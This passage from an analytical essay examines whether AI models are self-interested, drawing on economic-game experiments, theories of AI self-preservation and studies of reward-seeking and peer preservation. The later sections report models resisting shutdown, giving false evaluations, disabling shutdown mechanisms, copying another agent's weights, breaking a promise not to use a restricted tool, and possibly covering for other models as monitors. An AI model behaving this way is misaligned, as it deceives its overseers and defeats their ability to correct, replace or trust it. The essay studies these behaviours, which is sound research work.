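Letting the weight vary from trial to trial doesn't help. Since o1 defected in 84% of its Prisoner's Dilemmas, its weight would have to be ½ or less in about 84% of trials, so it should have kept everything in about 84% of its dictator games. It kept everything in 16%. The mismatch is even clearer for DeepSeek-V3, which gave away almost half the points but cooperated only 3 times in 100.

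Fehr and Schmidt's inequality formula fits o1's play better because it predicts that dictators give either half or nothing, as o1 did. o1 gave nothing in 16% of trials, and its average gift of 42 points and standard deviation of 18.3 imply that it gave almost exactly half in the rest.

Now suppose that o1's penalties for being behind (α) and for being ahead (β) are both 0.6, so that it gives half as a dictator, and consider the Prisoner's Dilemma:

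- If the other player cooperates, cooperating gives both players 200 points, which has a utility of 200. Defecting gives o1 300 points and the other player none, which has a utility of 300 − 0.6 × 300 = 120.
- If the other player defects, cooperating leaves o1 with nothing and the other player with 300 points, which has a utility of −0.6 × 300 = −180. Defecting gives both players 100 points, which has a utility of 100.

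Cooperating is better only if the other player is more than 78% likely to cooperate. A player who likes equal splits can therefore defect out of fear of being exploited. Li and Shirado didn't ask the models what they expected, so we can't check whether o1 was this pessimistic.

No single α lets the formula fit o1's behavior in two more of Li and Shirado's games. In the ultimatum game, a responder with an α of 0.6 should reject offers below about 27 points out of 100, but o1 was willing to accept offers as low as 6.8 on average, which fits an α of about 0.08. In the other game, the model watches one player take points from another and can pay 6 points to fine the taker 30. If β is 0.6, paying is worthwhile only when α is above 0.35, yet o1 paid in 59 of 100 trials.

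The fines are also hard to reconcile with selfishness. A player interested only in its own points would never spend them to punish someone for robbing a stranger, but DeepSeek-R1, which never cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma or the public goods game, did so in all 100 trials.

We could add more terms until some utility function fitted every game, but Binmore's warning about such terms applies here too. Alternatively, each prompt may elicit a different familiar answer, such as an equal split in the dictator game and defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

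### Changing the numbers and the words

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested five models in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma about a criminal interrogation. Each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received no penalty and the other player received 10. Han and colleagues then multiplied all the penalties by each of ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000.

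Since the unit of utility is arbitrary, a utility maximizer that cares only about its own penalties should play the same way whatever scale the penalties are on. All five models changed their behaviour with the scale. Grok 4.20 cooperated in 27% of decisions at one scale and 91% at another, and the other four models' cooperation rates varied by 8 to 24 percentage points.

Han and colleagues note that the prediction assumes that the penalties make up the agent's whole utility. Suppose a player dislikes betraying its partner as much as it dislikes a penalty of 3 units. At the original scale, defecting saves it 2 units if the partner cooperates and 4 if the partner defects. At a tenth of that scale, defecting saves at most 0.4, so the player cooperates. At ten times the original scale, defecting saves at least 20, so it defects. A dislike of betrayal could explain a model that cooperates less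 as the stakes rise, but it would not explain Grok, which mostly defected when the stakes were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were larger.

Han and colleagues also told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. Grok and Alibaba's Qwen3 did so at every scale, and Qwen3's gap was 68 percentage points even at the larger scales. The researchers don't know why. They checked that they had recorded the penalties correctly, but not that the models understood the dilemma. If a model can't tell which option helps its partner, we can't infer from its choice whether it cares about that partner.

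Wording can affect models' choices as much as payoffs do. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked 82 models to choose between two options. Anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies unless at least about half of all people choose B. One version of the question begins with the chooser's own survival, and the other describes what happens to everyone. Apart from exact ties, the rule is the same in both. The models chose B in 4.3% of answers to the first version and 68.8% of answers to the second. Wang and Zhang treat B as the cooperative choice, which is debatable because everyone also survives if everyone chooses A. But a player who cared only about its own survival would choose A in both versions.

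### Generosity inside a model

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, instead of inferring motives from its answers. In a dictator game, the model gave away 49.1% of its money when told it was a generous decision maker, 22.1% when told it was a selfish one, and 46.4% when told neither.

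Zhang and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into simpler components called features, to find the 2,048 features that best distinguished the two conditions. When they replaced the features' activity under one prompt with their activity under the other, the model's giving shifted towards its level under the other prompt.

Zhang and colleagues also combined some of these features into a single adjustment that they could apply without calling the model generous or selfish. The adjustment worked in other games too. In the trust game, an investor hands over money that the other player may or may not return. The model normally invested 16.4% of its money, but 43.2% when they pushed its activity towards generosity and 2.8% when they pushed it the other way. The adjustment hardly changed its answers to three numerical puzzles unrelated to sharing.

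This is the best evidence here that something common to several games affects a model's answers, so at least this model isn't just giving a separate textbook solution to each game. It is weaker evidence about motives. Zhang and colleagues found the features by assigning the model a role, so the features may represent the sort of character it is playing rather than motives of its own. They also labelled features "self-interested" partly because the features made words such as "zero" and "minimal" more likely, but these words can describe a small gift without explaining why it is small. They caution that their labels are only descriptive.

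### Paying to spare animals

A model can help others without giving points to another player. In Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues' *HarvestBench* (2026), nine models drove tractors to bring in a corn harvest. When an animal blocked the way, a model could drive over it without penalty or go around it, which usually used 2 units of fuel. No crew ran out of fuel. One briefing told the models that their score depended on how much they harvested, how well they worked together and whether they behaved morally, without defining "morally". A second briefing left out morality.

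OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra drove over 0.4% of the animals it met when the briefing mentioned morality, and all of them when it didn't. All six reasoning models that Brazilek and colleagues could compare drove over at least 84% of the animals when the briefing didn't mention morality. DeepSeek V3.1 considered that it might be meant to avoid them, but reasoned that "the briefing doesn't mention any penalty".

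It would be strange to call this selfish, since the saved fuel belonged to the farm. The models were indifferent to the animals, at least when their instructions didn't mention morality. We also don't know whether Terra cared about the animals when it spared them. Brazilek and colleagues say a model might have spared them to score well, or because the briefing reminded it that consequences matter.

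Some models traded off animals against fuel, much as Andreoni and Miller's students responded to the price of giving. Under the morality briefing, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 hit 17% of the animals when going around them took 1 unit of fuel and 38.7% when it took 8 units.

Reasoning made models kinder in this game. Brazilek and colleagues found that when the briefing mentioned morality, Claude Haiku 4.5 hit 94.3% of the animals with reasoning off and 4.5% with it on. In Li and Shirado's games, reasoning usually had the opposite effect. Both results make sense if reasoning helps a model work out what a task seems to require, which may be scoring the most points in one case and behaving morally in another. None of these experiments tests this explanation directly, but it fits the results better than the idea that reasoning makes models selfish.

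### Why the tests still matter

Defection has the same consequences whatever the motive. If a company's purchasing agent contributes nothing to a shared fund, the other members lose the same amount whether the agent is greedy, is loyal to the company or thinks it is answering an exam question. When Li and Shirado had groups of four models play a public goods game for ten rounds, groups of only GPT-4o earned about five times as many points as groups of only o1. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it benefited from GPT-4o's contributions.

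Cooperation rates can also reveal changes that users would otherwise miss. Affonso imagines a company that replaces GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini and expects its purchasing agent to behave as before. By Affonso's figures, the agent would go from defecting about half the time to about 94% of the time.

A warning of this kind is useful only if the model behaves in the company's work as it did in the test. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in at least 96 of 100 trials of Li and Shirado's Prisoner's Dilemma and public goods game, but Affonso found that it cooperated only 8.3% of the time in repeated games with different instructions and opponents. Small details can matter too. When Brazilek and colleagues deleted four lines about how the tractor worked, the share of animals that Sonnet 5 drove over fell from 18% to about 3%. A company that wants to know how an agent will negotiate should therefore test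 it on negotiations like its own, with the instructions it will use.

It also helps to know why a model defects, because the remedy depends on the reason. Telling a model to value everyone's points may work if it was only solving for its own, but not if it has misunderstood the payoffs. Cobben and colleagues tried several remedies that didn't require knowing the reason. The best, adding a trusted mediator who recommended an action to each side, raised the share of choices that were best for everyone by 31 percentage points. Contracts were less reliable. In the stories based on Chicken, models that learned the other side would swerve often went straight, and the share of games that ended in a crash rose from 6% to 38%.

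## Whether a goal-directed AI would be self-interested

An AI agent that works towards a goal for months has a use for money, computing power and its own continued operation because they help it reach the goal, whereas a language model has no use for the 100 points it keeps in a game. Some researchers therefore expect such agents to protect themselves even if nobody gives them a wish to survive. Others expect competition to make AI systems selfish, and some doubt that a system without feelings has any interests to pursue.

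### Survival as a means

A robot whose goal is to play good chess has a reason to keep people from switching it off, because it can't play chess when it is off. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, uses the same reasoning to argue that the robot has reasons to acquire resources, which may improve its play, and to copy itself, since copies can play more games. It also has a reason to resist changes to its goal, because a new goal would mean less chess. He calls these tendencies "drives" and thinks that companies and committees have them too. He allows for a few exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off.

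In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) imagines a roboticist who keeps trying to unplug a chess-playing robot. The robot values its survival only as a means to playing chess, but nothing in its utility function counts against murder, so it has a reason to kill the roboticist.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, also argue that self-preservation is useful for almost any goal. They do not expect AI systems to be malicious, but a system with a strong drive to preserve itself would have to stop humans from shutting it down, and it would benefit from hiding its aims while it was weaker than humans. They add that some people might make survival an end in itself for an AI, a few because they would like AI to replace humanity and others perhaps because they want a companion that seems more human.

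Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, cites experiments in which AI agents resisted deactivation, misrepresented what they were doing or tried to copy themselves to other machines. Chin attributes this self-protective behaviour to the pursuit of goals by agents that have tools and understand their situation, rather than to a survival instinct. That is plausible, but the behaviour alone can't confirm it, because a model that had picked up a fear of death from human writing would also resist deactivation. To tell these explanations apart, we need a case in which the agent's goal conflicts with its survival.

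### A better successor

Suppose an AI agent runs a factory and wants the world to contain as many units of some product as possible. If its owners keep it, it will make 100 units. If they replace it with a successor that has the same goal, the successor will make 120. The agent should accept replacement, because its goal does not depend on who makes the units.

Two other agents would refuse. One wants units but also values its own survival as much as 50 units. The other cares only about units it makes itself.

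| What the agent wants | Utility if kept | Utility if replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Units, whoever makes them | 100 | 120 |
| Units, plus its own survival | 150 | 120 |
| Units that it makes itself | 100 | 0 |

All three maximize their own utility, but only the second values survival for its own sake. To tell it apart from the third, we can offer each a way to make 110 units that would destroy the agent. The third accepts, since 110 is more than 100, but the second refuses because it would lose the 50 units it gets from surviving. An agent that accepts replacement may still value survival. If it valued survival at only 10 units, it would also give way to the successor, because 120 is more than 110.

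Refusal is hard to interpret too, because the agent may doubt that the successor shares its goal. Suppose a successor with a different goal would make no units. If the agent thinks the goals match with probability p, it expects 120p units from replacement, which is more than the 100 it would make itself only if p is above 5/6. An agent that is 80% sure expects 96 units from replacement and refuses, even if it does not care about itself. According to Omohundro, even a system with many copies would usually try to preserve itself, because it is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of theirs. The owners could let the agent inspect the successor until it had no doubts. If it still refused, it must have some other reason.

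LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions the opposite case, in which an AI system may decide to destroy itself so that a stronger system with the same goal can take over. The entry calls this a rare exception, which seems right for now, because developers often replace models but seldom try to give the new model exactly the old one's goals.

Agents have good reason to care about changes to their goals. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes simulations of an agent that builds cars and avoids creating successors with reward functions that would lead them to act differently. The agent preferred building petrol cars to electric ones, for which its reward was 1. It did not avoid raising a successor's reward for electric cars to an amount below 2, because the successor would still have built petrol cars. It did avoid raising the reward to exactly 2, because the successor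 might then have built either. The agent was protecting the results that its goal would produce, and it would let the goal itself change if the results stayed the same.

An agent might also change its own goal. Suppose the factory agent could rewrite its utility function so that doing nothing scored 1,000. The plan is worth nothing if the agent judges it by its current goal, because it produces no units, but 1,000 if the agent judges it by the new goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of its modifications and uses its current utility function to judge the future. "Harmless" here means that the agent will not abandon its original goal, though people may want it to if that goal is a bad one.

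Some designers want agents that always accept being shut down or replaced. *Existential Indifference* (2026) proposes rewarding an agent separately for each task, so that it gains nothing by still existing for the next one, and also rewarding it for making shutdown easy and helping to develop its successors. This second reward needs careful tuning. If the factory agent got 30 units' worth of utility for stepping aside, it would favour a successor that made only 80 units, since 80 + 30 is more than 100. It might even try to arrange such a replacement when its owners wanted to keep it.

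Developers could also run the replacement test on real systems. Bengio and colleagues point out that if a self-preserving AI learns that a new version will replace it, it may rush to act against people, even if it is unsure of success. Developers might get it to reveal its aims by faking this situation, though the experiment would need great care. A model that recognized the fake could behave well until the test was over.

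When Anthropic interviewed Claude Sonnet 3.6 before retiring it, the model was generally neutral about its retirement. It asked Anthropic to standardize such interviews and to give more support to users who had come to value particular models. This is only weak evidence that the model placed no value on its survival, because training shapes what models say about themselves and the interview gave it no opportunity to act.

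### Selfishness as the spread of information

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection will make AI agents selfish whatever goals their designers choose. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Hendrycks thinks AI agents will meet all three, since companies will use many different agents, base new ones on old ones and copy those that do best.

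Suppose 99% of the agents that businesses use follow the rule "never break the law", and 1% follow the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The second group has more options, so it earns its owners slightly more. If the first group grows by 10% a month and the second by 20%, the second will be in the majority after 53 months. This can happen even if no agent wants more copies of itself and no business wants dishonest agents.

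Hendrycks calls an organism selfish if it tends to make its own information more likely to spread, often at the expense of others. A lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense because its genes spread when it fathers cubs of its own. When Hendrycks applies the word to AI, he states that it "does not refer to conscious selfish intent". For example, he says that an AI that takes over a task and leaves a person without a job is often behaving selfishly without any intent.

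This differs from ordinary selfishness, and an agent can have either without the other. A medical AI that cares only about its patients is selfish in Hendrycks's sense if hospitals copy it widely and it displaces other systems and staff. An AI that cared only about itself, but pursued its interests so badly that nobody copied it, would not be selfish in that sense. In the replacement test, whether an agent that gives way to its successor is promoting its own information depends on how much the successor resembles it.

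Hendrycks sometimes goes beyond his definition, as when he writes that selfish AIs will have "no motivation to cooperate with humans". We can't infer an agent's motives from its success at spreading. Being useful is one way to spread, and it comes first in his list of traits that selection might favour, followed by only appearing useful. His argument is therefore most convincing for work in which customers can't easily tell the two apart. If they can, selection may favour agents that serve them well, though not necessarily agents that treat others well.

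### Whether self-interest needs welfare

An AI without welfare can't be self-interested in the ordinary sense, and *A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman, 2026) denies that AIs have welfare. Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, writes that AIs "do not feel, experience, or suffer" and have no innate preferences or underlying motivations. Cassel and colleagues review both sides of the debate. Some researchers think language models could have a form of sentience, or enough agency of their own to have welfare, while the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being a living organism.

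Even if Suleyman is right about feelings, Omohundro's argument still holds, because the chess robot's reason to avoid being unplugged comes from its goal, and Suleyman accepts that AIs accomplish goals that humans set. He also worries that training a model to think it may be conscious could make it act as though it had rights. If so, an AI with no welfare could still protect itself as if it had some.

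The answer also depends on what welfare is. Cassel and colleagues contrast theories on which welfare consists of good and bad experiences with theories on which it consists of getting what one prefers. If welfare consists of experiences, a factory agent that experiences nothing has no welfare, so being replaced is neither good nor bad for it.

On the simplest theory of the second kind, the agent does have welfare, because it prefers more units to fewer. Replacement would then make it better off, since the world would contain 120 units instead of 100, even though the agent would no longer exist. By the same reasoning, the woman who would rather a stranger had the 10 pounds would be pursuing her own good by giving them up. Someone who finds this absurd can count only preferences about one's own life toward welfare. In that case the factory agent has no welfare at stake, because all its preferences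 are about units.

Behaviour that looks like an attempt to avoid pain doesn't settle whether an AI is self-interested either. Euronews' *Can AI feel pain?* (2026) reported a study in which AI models chose to harm users to escape a pain-like state. Salvaggio's *What the ‘AI Torture Chamber’ Debate Got Wrong About the Research* (2026) points out that the study claims only that the models behaved *as if* they were in pain. We would call a person selfish for harming others to escape pain, but the same behaviour in a model would be just as dangerous to users if the model felt nothing.

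### Which self?

It is usually clear whose interests count as a person's own, but an AI's "self" could refer to several things, and an agent that protected one of them might sacrifice the others.

| What counts as the self | Would it accept a better successor? |
|---|---|
| The running instance, one copy at work on one task | No, if its run would end |
| The weights, the numbers that a model learns in training | No, if its owners would delete them |
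| The model family, such as all Claude models | Yes, if the successor belongs to the family |
| The score it receives | Yes, if accepting would raise its score |
| The goal | Yes, if the successor shares it |

The evidence is strongest for the score that a grader, which may be a program or another model, gives a model's behaviour during training. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) is about models that learn to pursue the grader's judgment instead of the objective their developers intended. These models behave the same as models that pursue the intended objective as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made the grader's judgment conflict with the intended objective.

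In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. The first copy's documents implied that graders reward one style of computer code while OpenAI's leadership prefers another, and the second copy's documents implied the reverse. The researchers then measured how much more often the first copy used the first style than the second copy did. If the first copy used it 80% of the time and the second 30%, the "grader gap" would be 50 percentage points. A model that sided with the leadership would have a negative gap.

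They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on, while the gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. The latest version's honesty also depended heavily on its beliefs about the grader. In one test, it had to promise not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. Whether it kept the promise depended largely on whether it believed that graders reward honesty or finishing the task. To check the method, they also measured a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on its tasks. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

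This is good evidence that some models do what they think will earn a high score, but it doesn't show that they want the score for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues note that a model may value the grader's approval in itself or seek it to protect some other objective, for example by avoiding modification, and their measure doesn't distinguish these motives.

Such a model might want any of several things. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes AIs that want a high reward on the current task, AIs that want training to reinforce each of their actions, and AIs that want people to deploy them. These differences affect how easily a developer could satisfy the AI. According to Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a developer could easily satisfy an AI that wanted only a high score by giving it one. An AI that wanted its own weights to have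 influence in the world would be much harder to satisfy.

### Models that protect other models

AI models sometimes protect other AI systems. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested eight models. In one scenario, a model had to grade another agent's financial results, which deserved a grade that would lead to that agent's shutdown. In another, it had to clear a server that held the other agent's weights. All eight models sometimes protected the other agent without being told to, by giving false evaluations, disabling shutdown mechanisms or copying weights elsewhere. They did this more often for agents that had been cooperative in the past, at rates of up to 99%.

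*Peer Preservation in LLMs* reports a partial replication, in which five of the models behaved in much the same way. But when the other agent was replaced by a human employee who would lose his job, four models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. This counts against the idea that these models treat AI systems in general as part of their "self". At least one of the models, Kimi K2.5, had not simply misunderstood its task. In 99% of the cases in which it misbehaved, it acknowledged a conflict with its instructions in its written reasoning and gave a justification.

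Potter warned against inferring loyalty from the results. In Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders*, she says that the name describes "the outcome" and is "not claiming an intrinsic motive". John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai told Axios that he would expect models that learn from human writing to behave this way, since people tend to protect one another. Other critics suspected that the models recognized the scenarios as artificial.

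There is some evidence that some models favour their own family. Cassel and colleagues counted how often models treated each other considerately, for example by giving up places in a shared computing queue or comforting an agent that had received abusive comments. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 38% of the time, and the four other models 27% to 32%. Claude and Google's Gemini showed more regard for models from their own families, while Grok treated other Grok models worse than models from other families.

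Claude seems to have responded more to the other agent's label than to the model behind it. In one setting, it shared resources 51% of the time with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 labeled as Opus 4.8, and 15% of the time with Opus 4.8 labeled as GPT-5.5. It usually said that it shared with supposed Claude models because this was efficient, and that it kept resources from others to focus on its task. Claude could be loyal to its model family, or it might just trust models that it expects to reason as it does.

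### A group as a larger self

In August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that some AI agents had given up their own tasks to help a group. According to Cassel and colleagues, METR's investigators interpreted this as "a general inclination to help their peers". Cassel and colleagues suggest that the agents may instead have identified with the whole group, so that each was helping a larger "self".

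It would be hard to tell these explanations apart. Srinivasa and Deshmukh (2022), in *AI and the Sense of Self*, propose giving AI agents an "elastic" self that can include others, much as parents identify with their children. If Ann's self includes Bob to a degree γ, her utility in a Prisoner's Dilemma is

u = (a + γb) / (1 + γ)

where a is her payoff and b is his. This ranks the outcomes exactly as a weight of γ on Bob's payoff does, so her choices can't show whether she regards Bob as part of herself or cares about him as a separate person.

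Another explanation is that the agents were doing as they were told. In i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026), Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University, points to an agent that at first doubted whether the sacrifice was worthwhile but went ahead after others repeatedly urged it to. Developers train models to be helpful and agreeable, which may make them easy to persuade. Rubin also suggests that the agents may have learned self-sacrifice from human writing, or from training that rewarded them as a group.

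Group rewards can make sacrifice worthwhile, as shared rewards did for the agents that cleaned the river in Clean Up. Suppose five agents each have a 20% chance of solving a task, for an expected total of one success. If one agent skips the task to test a method that raises the others' chances to 40%, the expected total rises to 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. Training on the group's total would favour this sacrifice, and the habit might persist when agents were scored separately. Rubin stresses that all three explanations are hypotheses.

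An experiment could separate concern for the group from obedience by varying how much the group would gain from a sacrifice while keeping the requests the same. Agents that cared about the group would refuse a sacrifice they could see was pointless, while agents that were following instructions would still make it.

### Two mistaken inferences

Anyone who infers that an AI is selfish because it maximizes a utility function will misjudge how to bargain with it. An offer of continued operation might persuade an agent that valued its own survival, but the agent that wants only units would accept only if doing so led to more units.

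An AI can also be unsafe without being selfish. Suppose a hospital's AI cares only about saving patients. It expects to save 100 lives if it stays in operation, and it wrongly believes its successor would save only 80, when the true figure is 120. It has a reason to resist replacement for its patients' sake, and if it succeeds, 20 more people will die. A selfish AI that wanted only a high score would be easier to replace, since the hospital could give it the score and then replace it.

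Concern for other AI systems can also be dangerous. Developers often use one model to check another's work, and the check fails if the first model covers up for the second. Cassel and colleagues note that a model may have a motive to shield other models from shutdown or surveillance if it regards these as harmful to them. They have not shown that this happens, but the models in the Berkeley study did protect other agents by disabling shutdown mechanisms, whatever their motives.
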